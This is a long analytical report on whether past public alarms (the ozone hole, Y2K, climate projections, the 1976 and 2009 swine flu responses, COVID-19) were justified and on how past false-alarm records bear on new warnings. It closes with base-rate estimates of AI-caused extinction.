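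No one can observe what would have happened to the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can test most of the steps by which the chemicals it controls would have damaged the layer. Chemists have measured the reactions in laboratories. Instruments on balloons, aircraft and satellites have recorded chlorine rising and ozone falling where the theory predicts. The ozone hole opened before the treaty, so part of the harm had already happened when governments acted. The World Meteorological Organization reports that since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. The ozone layer has begun to recover.

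The size of the hole in any one year is a much poorer test. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The polar vortex was unusually large in 2026 because the weather systems that normally disrupt it were weak, not because the treaty had failed. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger, or roughly 10% to 20%, if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

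The ozone layer is still decades away from full recovery. In their 2022 assessment, scientists working for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the NOAA Chemical Sciences Laboratory's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

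In 2006, experts expected ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine to return to 1980 levels by 2049, but by 2022 they expected it to take until 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the later date partly to better estimates of how long the gases last and partly to larger emissions than expected, including leaks from old equipment.

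Some of these emissions come from companies using the gases as raw materials for other chemicals, which the treaty still allows. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline, but it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimated that 3.6% typically leaks and calculated that this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by another seven years, to about 2073. The alarm raised in 1974 was justified, though people who thought the treaty had fully solved the problem were somewhat too optimistic.

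### The year 2000 problem

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. They expected companies to replace the programs long before 2000 (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, 1999). Many of the programs were still running in the 1990s. For someone born in 1965, a program that calculated age by subtracting two-digit years would get the correct answer of 34 in 1999 (99 − 65), but −65 in 2000 (00 − 65). Depending on the program, such an error could cause a nonsensical date on a letter, a wrong payment or a crash.

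The year 2000 computer fault, often called Y2K, was certainly real. People disagreed about how much would fail at once, and whether failures would spread through banks, telephone networks and power grids, which depend on each other. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or "a major worldwide recession".

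Estimates of the cost of fixing the year 2000 problem vary widely. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up to coordinate the work, estimated that private organisations spent $200 billion worldwide. The research firm Gartner had earlier forecast a total of $300 billion to $600 billion. The figures differ partly because many companies replaced old systems that they would soon have replaced anyway, and could count the whole cost or none of it.

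Things did go wrong in January 2000. Payments by Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, arrived late. Some credit card companies charged customers twice, a spy satellite system worked less well for a time, emergency telephone lines failed in several places, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. One of the more harmful errors, discovered later, was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

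There were probably many more failures than the public heard about. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them. Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But nobody disputes that the power stayed on, and failures that organisations can keep secret are seldom catastrophic.

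### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The Senate committee concluded that the danger had been real and the spending necessary. The cooperation center agreed, and said that "millions of dedicated officials, managers, and technicians" had averted a crisis. Both had helped to lead the effort they were judging. The critics' best argument is that countries and firms that did little to prepare seem to have had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this case in 2005, pointing to Italy and to the many small businesses that took no precautions. He thought it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

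The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied that the comparison between countries was misleading. Low spenders usually had less to repair and started later, when repairs were far cheaper. In 1996, fixing one line of business software cost $1 to $2. Experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools reduced it to a few cents. Late starters could also read about what others had already tested, and some set their computers' clocks back. Italy's good outcome might therefore have depended heavily on American spending.

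The center's own figures are less reassuring than it suggested. Its spending index, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper tools and a later start could explain much of that gap, but it is so large that Sweden could also have wasted a lot of money.

Critics have firmer evidence on embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and power plant controls. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests indicated a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Many of the most frightening predictions, including long winter power cuts, came from fear of these chips. Engineers had to run the tests to learn that the fear was exaggerated, so the money spent on testing was not wasted. Money spent replacing untested equipment may well have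 been.

Officials also became calmer before the date arrived. From September 1999 the cooperation center predicted few or no serious disruptions. Some people stockpiled goods anyway, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. The official forecast for January 2000 was roughly correct, though people who remember only the loudest warnings of 1998 forget this.

The center wrote that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". Several kinds of evidence could at least narrow it down:

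- **Unrepaired copies.** Engineers can set the clock forward on an old version of a program and see what happens. If payment systems stop, the repairs mattered. If they print "1900" at the top of a letter, they mattered much less.
- **Matched organisations.** Researchers could compare hospitals or banks that ran the same software, some of which repaired it in advance while others waited.
- **Repair records.** A list of the faults that programmers found, with the probable effect of each, would show how much of the work went on serious ones.

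Even good evidence about the few who waited for systems to fail before repairing them would reveal little about what would have happened if everyone had waited. Repairing things as they break works well when only a few break at a time. On January 1, 2000, companies had extra staff standing by and could switch to manual operation, which stopped small failures from growing. If nobody had made repairs in advance, the same staff would have faced far more failures on the same morning.

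The alarm about the year 2000 problem seems to have been partly justified. Old financial and administrative software depended heavily on dates, and leaving all of it unfixed would probably have caused serious economic disruption. Predictions that power grids would fail had much weaker support, and some of the money spent because of them achieved very little.

### Past projections of global warming

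The world has cut CFCs almost to nothing, but its carbon dioxide emissions are much higher than when scientists first warned about them. This is bad for the climate, but it means the warnings can be checked against measured temperatures. The temperature record has continued to grow while public attention to climate change has risen and fallen, most sharply during the pandemic.

In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) collected 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They compared the rate of warming in each projection with the rate observed after it was published. Ten of the 17 agreed with the observations within the margins of uncertainty.

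A projection can miss because the model is wrong about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers wrongly guessed how much gas people would emit, which depends on economics and politics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, comparing the warming per unit of extra trapped heat, and 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations.

The best-known miss is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, the year Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Their middle scenario overstated the later warming by about half, mainly because it assumed more methane and CFCs in the air than there turned out to be. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a danger to ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, which restricted them, helped widen the gap between the forecast and the actual warming.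 When the actual levels of greenhouse gases are taken into account, the model's projection is consistent with the warming that occurred.

This is a good record, but only for the global average. It doesn't show that scientists can forecast droughts in a particular country, the collapse of an ice sheet or the number of people who will die. Newer models aren't necessarily better, either. Several of the latest generation project faster warming than the evidence supports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gave them less weight in its main projections in 2021.

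### The "global cooling" of the 1970s

People who doubt warnings about global warming often say that scientists predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Some scientists did worry about cooling, because the Northern Hemisphere had become slightly colder since the 1940s and factory pollution was reflecting sunlight back into space. In 1975 *Newsweek* ran a much-quoted article called "The Cooling World".

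In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck reviewed climate research published from 1965 to 1979 and found 71 relevant papers. Seven predicted or pointed to cooling, 44 did so for warming, and 20 took neither position. Other scientists cited the papers on warming far more often. The count doesn't measure what the public believed, and magazine readers in 1975 may well have expected cooling, but they got that impression from a handful of scientists and the journalists who wrote about them.

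One of the seven was a 1971 paper by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, who later reduced the estimates of nuclear winter. They calculated that a fourfold increase in fine particles in the air could cool the planet by as much as 3.5°C. That increase did not happen, partly because governments cleaned up air pollution, and Schneider soon recognised that the paper had also underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. Its projection was one of the least accurate of the 17 that Hausfather and colleagues tested.

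### How far climate doom goes beyond the science

The IPCC's reports describe more deadly heat, worse floods, lost harvests and rising seas, but they do not forecast human extinction. A few activists and writers have predicted it, some with dates. Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist from the University of Arizona, told a New Zealand television programme in November 2016 that he could not imagine there being any humans on the planet in ten years, a period that ended in November 2026. Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in 2019 that science predicted the deaths of six billion people this century, but no mainstream assessment contains such a figure.

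Much of the gap comes from misunderstanding a deadline. In 2018 the IPCC calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5°C. Many people took this to mean that the world would end in twelve years, but it was a deadline for a policy target, and the damage from missing it grows gradually. Such beliefs are widespread. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed".

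In October 2025, Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft and a large donor to climate technology and global health, criticized the doomsday view of climate change. In his memo *Three tough truths about climate*, published shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, he wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, above all for poor countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He argued that this view had made people focus too much on near-term emissions targets and too little on health, farming and prosperity, which protect people in a warmer world.

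Climate scientists objected mainly to the conclusion Gates drew from the claim about extinction, and few disputed the claim itself. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania said Gates had it backwards, because nothing threatens developing countries more than the climate crisis. Kristie Ebi, who studies climate and health at the University of Washington, agreed that negotiators should concentrate on human wellbeing, but thought Gates assumed clean technology would spread quickly while everything else stayed the same. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton expected opponents of climate policy to misuse the memo. President Trump promptly announced that Gates had admitted being wrong and that the "Climate Change Hoax" was beaten, which Gates called a misreading.

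Gates was right that many people believe something the science does not support. But that does not settle how to divide money and effort, which is mostly what he and the scientists were arguing about.

The US government went much further than Gates. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers who argued that warming would do less economic harm than commonly believed and that aggressive policies against it might do more harm than good. More than 85 scientists replied with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting published research. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for most federal limits on them.

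The prevention paradox is beginning to affect this debate too. About ten years ago, studies of climate damage often used a scenario in which the world warmed by more than 4°C by 2100. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 estimate for existing policies was 2.8°C. Some people conclude that scientists exaggerated, others that climate policy and cheap solar power are working, and both are partly right. The older scenario assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold this century. Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this was already unlikely, so the lower estimate partly corrects a poor assumption. The rest of the drop came from changes people made, often because of the warnings. Researchers still disagree about how large each part is.

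## Past alarms: swine flu in 1976 and 2009, and COVID-19

In 1976 the American government prepared for a deadly influenza that never spread. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic that proved milder than many people had feared. COVID-19 later killed millions. This sequence raises the question of whether an alarm that looks false leads people to ignore the next one.

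### The 1976 plan to vaccinate every American

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began reporting respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review requested by the health secretary, explains why this worried experts. The virus seemed to have passed from person to person, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies to it. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Many also thought that influenza pandemics occurred about once a decade, and the last had started in 1968.

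Investigators identified 13 sick soldiers, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected several hundred more. But it stopped spreading within the camp, which held 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). Nobody found human-to-human cases anywhere else in the world.

CDC's director, David Sencer, had to decide quickly. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters afterwards, which would have delayed any new production by several months. In March, Sencer recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for the whole population and pay the states to administer it. He argued in his memo that the administration could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald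 Ford agreed after meeting scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. Congress provided $135 million.

The programme ran into trouble before public vaccination began. Children did not respond to a single dose, and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits. Congress did so in August, hurried by an outbreak among war veterans in Philadelphia that at first looked like influenza but turned out to be Legionnaires' disease. Vaccination began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. On December 16, when swine flu had still not appeared, officials suspended the programme because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes kills.

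*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 cases of the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977. Of these patients, 532 had recently been vaccinated and 543 had not. Because only about a fifth of Americans had taken the vaccine, the syndrome was roughly four times as common among the vaccinated. The study estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, or around 20 deaths.

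### Whether the decision was wrong at the time

Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that "all-out action was a mistake", and not only because the pandemic never came. Almost every expert Sencer heard from thought a pandemic less likely than not. But Sencer and his superior at the health department refused to put a number on the risk, so Ford knew only that a pandemic was a "possibility" and could not tell whether it was becoming more or less likely. Sencer's memo also combined two decisions with different deadlines. The government had to order the vaccine in March to have any by the autumn, but it could decide later whether to inject it. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine but held off injecting it until a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

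In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the decision thirty years later. They had feared that once a second outbreak appeared, the disease would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. A quiet summer was not reassuring, because in 1918 the first American outbreak came in spring but the virus spread widely only in late summer. They argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. But they accepted that starting the injections on the evidence of Fort Dix alone was open to serious question. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised both CDC and Ford, conceded less in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, where he stood by his "unyielding position" that people should have the vaccine immediately.

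A rough calculation shows why Sencer's argument was persuasive. If there was a 1% chance of another 1918, and it would have killed 500,000 Americans, the expected loss was 5,000 lives, far more than were lost to the vaccine. But this compares mass vaccination with doing nothing, and a better comparison is with stockpiling the vaccine, which would have avoided nearly all the side effects and lost only the time needed to distribute the doses. Officials in states that doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg they could have vaccinated people within two months.

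The 2009 pandemic suggests that two months might have been fast enough. The virus reached 74 countries within about two months of its discovery, so Sencer was right to fear rapid spread. But most deaths in the northern hemisphere came in November and December, more than half a year after the first cases. A deadlier virus might have left less time.

Ordering the vaccine in March 1976 was therefore reasonable given what people knew. Beginning mass injections in October, after nearly eight months without another outbreak, was much harder to justify, and at least one CDC adviser had said in March that the vaccine should be stored rather than given. The main mistake was failing to plan for the most likely outcome, that there would be no further outbreak.

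### The 2009 pandemic and the charge of exaggeration

In April 2009 a new influenza virus from pigs began to infect people in Mexico and the United States. WHO declared a pandemic on June 11, which triggered vaccine contracts that several European governments had already signed. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. In July, Britain's chief medical officer gave 65,000 deaths as a worst case for planning, and by the following spring the country had recorded fewer than 500.

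The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe investigated the handling of the 2009 pandemic after Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, proposed a motion called "Faked pandemics". The British politician Paul Flynn led the inquiry, and his report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), concluded that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger, wasted public money and frightened people without good reason. Flynn also suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic. WHO would not name the experts on its emergency committee or publish their financial interests. Some critics said that it had removed severity from its description of a pandemic just before declaring one, but WHO denied changing the definition. In June 2010 the assembly adopted a resolution that made similar criticisms to Flynn's report.

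WHO had meanwhile appointed its own review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the 1978 review. The committee found no direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, as CIDRAP reported in *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*. It also concluded that WHO had not exaggerated the severity of the pandemic, according to a summary by ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency. But it agreed with part of Flynn's complaint. It found that WHO had failed to manage possible conflicts of interest, as Zarocostas (2011) reported in *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*. It also criticized the secrecy about the emergency committee and a "needlessly complex" definition of a pandemic, as Cheng (2011) reported in *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*.

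A committee that WHO appointed was not fully independent of it. Still, Flynn's case for commercial influence rested mostly on what WHO had kept secret. That secrecy was a good reason to demand openness but weak evidence of commercial influence.

Much of the dispute about severity came from an unreliable count of the dead. By August 2010 laboratories had confirmed 18,449 deaths worldwide, far fewer than people expect from a pandemic. But doctors test only a small share of patients who die of influenza, and many die of bacterial pneumonia or a heart condition that the infection made worse. Researchers therefore estimate the toll by comparing deaths during an epidemic with the normal number for the season. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* pointed out in 2010 that the death tolls of earlier pandemics came from estimates of this kind, so comparing them with confirmed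 deaths was misleading.

*Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) made such an estimate by extrapolating from weekly or monthly death records in 20 countries to the rest of the world.

| | Deaths worldwide | Share under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic, confirmed by laboratories (to August 2010) | 18,449 | – |
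| 2009 pandemic, modelled respiratory deaths (April–December 2009) | 123,000–203,000 | 62–85% |
| Average influenza season before 2009, modelled respiratory deaths | 148,000–249,000 | 19% |

The modelled toll is seven to eleven times the confirmed one, although it covers a shorter period and leaves out deaths that doctors attributed to other causes, such as heart attacks. It is about the same as in an ordinary influenza season, but the victims were much younger, and about three times as many people under 65 died as in a normal year. The estimates are least certain for the poorest regions, because the death records covered only about 35% of the world's population and included just one African country.

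Simonsen and colleagues also found that the death rate was almost 20 times higher in some countries in the Americas than in most of Europe. It was about 5 per 100,000 people in Mexico and Argentina, compared with an average of 0.3 in France, Germany and Spain. European politicians who thought the danger exaggerated were judging it from countries with low death rates.

When WHO declared the 2009 swine flu pandemic, it correctly said that the virus was spreading around the world and that its severity appeared moderate. The alarm was false only in that national planners prepared for far more deaths than occurred. Fewer people died because the virus was milder than it might have been. The prevention paradox does not explain the difference, because the vaccine arrived too late to have much effect on deaths in 2009.

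### Warnings before COVID-19

Fineberg wrote "We were lucky this time" in the preface to the review committee's final report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). The committee found the world "ill-prepared for a severe pandemic" and warned that one could kill tens of millions of people. It proposed an emergency fund of at least $100 million, according to AFP's *No evidence WHO in cahoots with vaccine makers* (2011). WHO did not set up such a fund until 2015, after an Ebola epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa.

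In 2015 Bill Gates warned a conference audience that a virus was more likely than a war to kill ten million people in the coming decades. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise revealed shortages of equipment and confusion about who was in charge. That September the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that WHO and the World Bank had created, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people.

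About three quarters of countries had a pandemic plan by 2009, but plans cost much less than supplies and staff. The United States distributed about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and mostly failed to replace them. In early 2020 the stockpile held around 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion. Even experts found it hard to judge how ready a country was. An international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness.

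Many people still thought the fear was excessive when the virus began to spread. In late February 2020, President Trump said that American cases would soon be "close to zero". That same week Cass Sunstein, who had helped develop the theory of availability cascades, wrote that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be", because people tend to focus on a frightening outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. By the end of March he was defending strict and costly precautions. On March 17 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis complained that governments were acting without reliable data, and calculated that on fairly optimistic assumptions the virus might kill about 10,000 Americans. He meant this as an illustration, not a forecast, but the official American death toll passed that number within three weeks and eventually exceeded 1.1 million.

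WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people died worldwide in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Countries reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in those years. The larger figure includes people who died because hospitals were full, and is reduced by the deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as those from road accidents. As in 2009, the confirmed count was much too low, but this time the scale of the disaster was obvious to most people.

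### Preparedness since COVID-19

By 2026, disease had almost disappeared from Gallup's list of the most important problems facing the United States, but WHO's members adopted the first international pandemic agreement on May 20, 2025, five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

The agreement has not yet taken effect because an annex is unfinished. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. They had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026, but that November they reaffirmed a new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

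In September 2026 negotiators still disagreed about which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how an advisory group should report. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that delegations thought the details too important to rush. One of the agreement's architects took the opposite view in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou returned to help lead the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

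Funding has been harder to protect than the negotiations. In 2025 the US government cancelled about $11 billion in public health grants left over from the pandemic, though courts blocked some of the cuts. It also ended a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine and wound down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been fastest to develop against COVID-19. WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, a fifth less than its staff had proposed, mainly because the United States was leaving, which it did in January 2026.

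Fading attention explains only part of this. Some of the grants were emergency money that would have run out anyway, and the officials who stopped the mRNA projects said they doubted the vaccines worked well enough. The Trump administration left WHO partly out of anger at WHO's handling of COVID-19. People who remember a disaster vividly can still cut the programmes meant to prevent another if they blame those programmes for what went wrong.

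### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

Most research on the "cry wolf" effect concerns the weather, because forecasters issue enough warnings to compare. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people decided each night whether to salt the roads, with advice from a computer. For one group, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and for another, 38 of 56 (68%). The second group trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate, but the groups' false alarm rates also differed only moderately. Two of the eleven additional recommendations were correct, so the extra caution had some value. Warnings worked best when they gave the probability of freezing, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included,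 New Research Suggests*, whereas Sencer had refused to give Ford any probability.

Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12–29% more deaths, after controlling for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck.

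Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect when they surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?*. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that, and their estimates were unrelated to the true rate in their county. The true rate also didn't predict whether they took shelter. If people don't know how often local warnings are wrong, the false alarm rate probably doesn't make them ignore the next one, and something else about those areas may explain the deaths. However, the survey relied on what people said they did, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties.

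Repeated false alarms can wear down trust in a single source. The magazine Nautilus interviewed residents of Carnation, a town where an evacuation siren has gone off by mistake many times. One said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision.

Pandemic warnings are much rarer, and 33 years separated the two swine flu alarms. Neustadt and Fineberg predicted in 1978 that critics would accuse CDC of crying "wolf" when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. They thought the general public had hardly changed its mind, but saw a lasting effect on doctors, journalists, politicians and the officials involved. The new health secretary had dismissed Sencer in February 1977. The episode also led to more planning. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that before 1976, officials had mostly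 planned for a new virus only after it appeared. When swine flu returned in 2009, the American government ordered vaccine for much of the population despite the memory of 1976.

The 2009 pandemic left clearer signs of distrust. In French national surveys, the share of adults unfavourable to vaccination rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, and many of them objected to the swine flu vaccine in particular. WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, and some observers thought the criticism of 2010 had made it cautious. Internal emails showed that officials were also worried about offending African governments and harming their economies. Wodarg, whose motion had started the European inquiry, became one of Germany's best-known sceptics about COVID-19 in March 2020, when he compared the alarm to that of 2009.

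None of this shows that the earlier alarms did much to reduce public belief in the danger of COVID-19. Concern rose within weeks in 2020, even in countries where people had refused the vaccine in 2009. The shortage of masks in the American stockpile had more to do with budgets than with disbelief. People seem to have distrusted mainly vaccines and the organisations that issued the warnings, and a real disaster can produce that distrust too. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, although the warning about COVID-19 had proved correct.

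## What a record of past alarms can show about a new one

People sometimes dismiss a new warning because earlier ones were wrong. Whether they should depends on how often such warnings are wrong, which is harder to count than it looks.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a book of case studies in which governments had ignored sound warnings. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of governments making the opposite mistake, acting on false warnings, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for a second volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

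They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against the suspected danger, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that danger.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
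| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the genuine false alarms were the American swine flu programme of 1976, officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the extra maize planted in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did far less damage than expected.

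Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They found that nearly a third of the alarms critics had listed as false were real dangers, which is good evidence that such lists are unreliable. Their count is poor evidence of how often warnings in general are right, because the cases came from people complaining about overregulation and so leave out warnings that nobody disputes. Nearly all of the cases concerned chemicals, food, medicines, radiation or pollution, and none was mainly a warning of human extinction.

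Counting only alarms that regulators acted on also leaves out many mistaken ones. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false and led British parents to vaccinate fewer children, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of overregulation, but someone deciding whether to believe a warning needs them too.

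The share of alarms that were real depends heavily on how doubtful cases are counted. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real or false, 88% were real. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false lowers the share to 65%, and counting the 32 unsettled ones as false too lowers it to 37%.

Some of the 28 "real" risks are doubtful too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The 28 include Love Canal, although Kuran and Sunstein had judged that nobody had proved it was a significant risk.

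### Choosing what to compare the alarm with

A *reference class* is the group of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that a single event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result."

One possible record is all the popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. Ben Landau-Taylor surveys them in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), from the fear of another world war after 1918 to overpopulation, nuclear winter and global warming, and observes that civilisation is still here. By that standard, every prediction has failed so far, but a failed prediction can still be right to warn of a catastrophe. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said the next war would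 wipe out European civilisation. The war that came did not, but it killed about 7% of Europe's people. Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

Repeated warnings are also hard to count. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) gives the example of a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine. If the doctor objects again at each higher dose, the warnings will look like repeated errors until the patient reaches a dose that does harm. Someone who has warned about each new generation of AI models since 2023 may likewise have raised one alarm, not several. Still, each safe dose is a reason to think the harmful dose is higher than the doctor first feared.

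In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, published by Resources for the Future, the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined the warnings behind 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Eighteen were valid. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others.

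Warnings about AI don't fit neatly on either side of Mazur's division. Many of the people who have warned of extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton, are leading AI researchers, but they mostly reached the public through open letters, interviews and resignations. Mazur's cases were also health hazards, so we can't simply apply their success rate of 18 in 31 to a warning of human extinction.

Another approach is to compare AI with earlier inventions, or with anything else that might resemble it. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made several such comparisons and got starting estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average was about 0.005% when AI was compared with other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism. The estimate was about 7% when based on what happened to other species after a much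 more intelligent one appeared, including the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived.

No invention has yet caused human extinction, so for that comparison Freitas-Groff had to estimate a rate from zero cases. Under the statistical assumption Freitas-Groff chose, the estimate after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven inventions give about 6% and eighty give about 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range Freitas-Groff reports. Another common assumption gives 1/(*n* + 2), which roughly doubles both figures. The estimate therefore depends mainly on which inventions someone counts as threatening and which formula they use.

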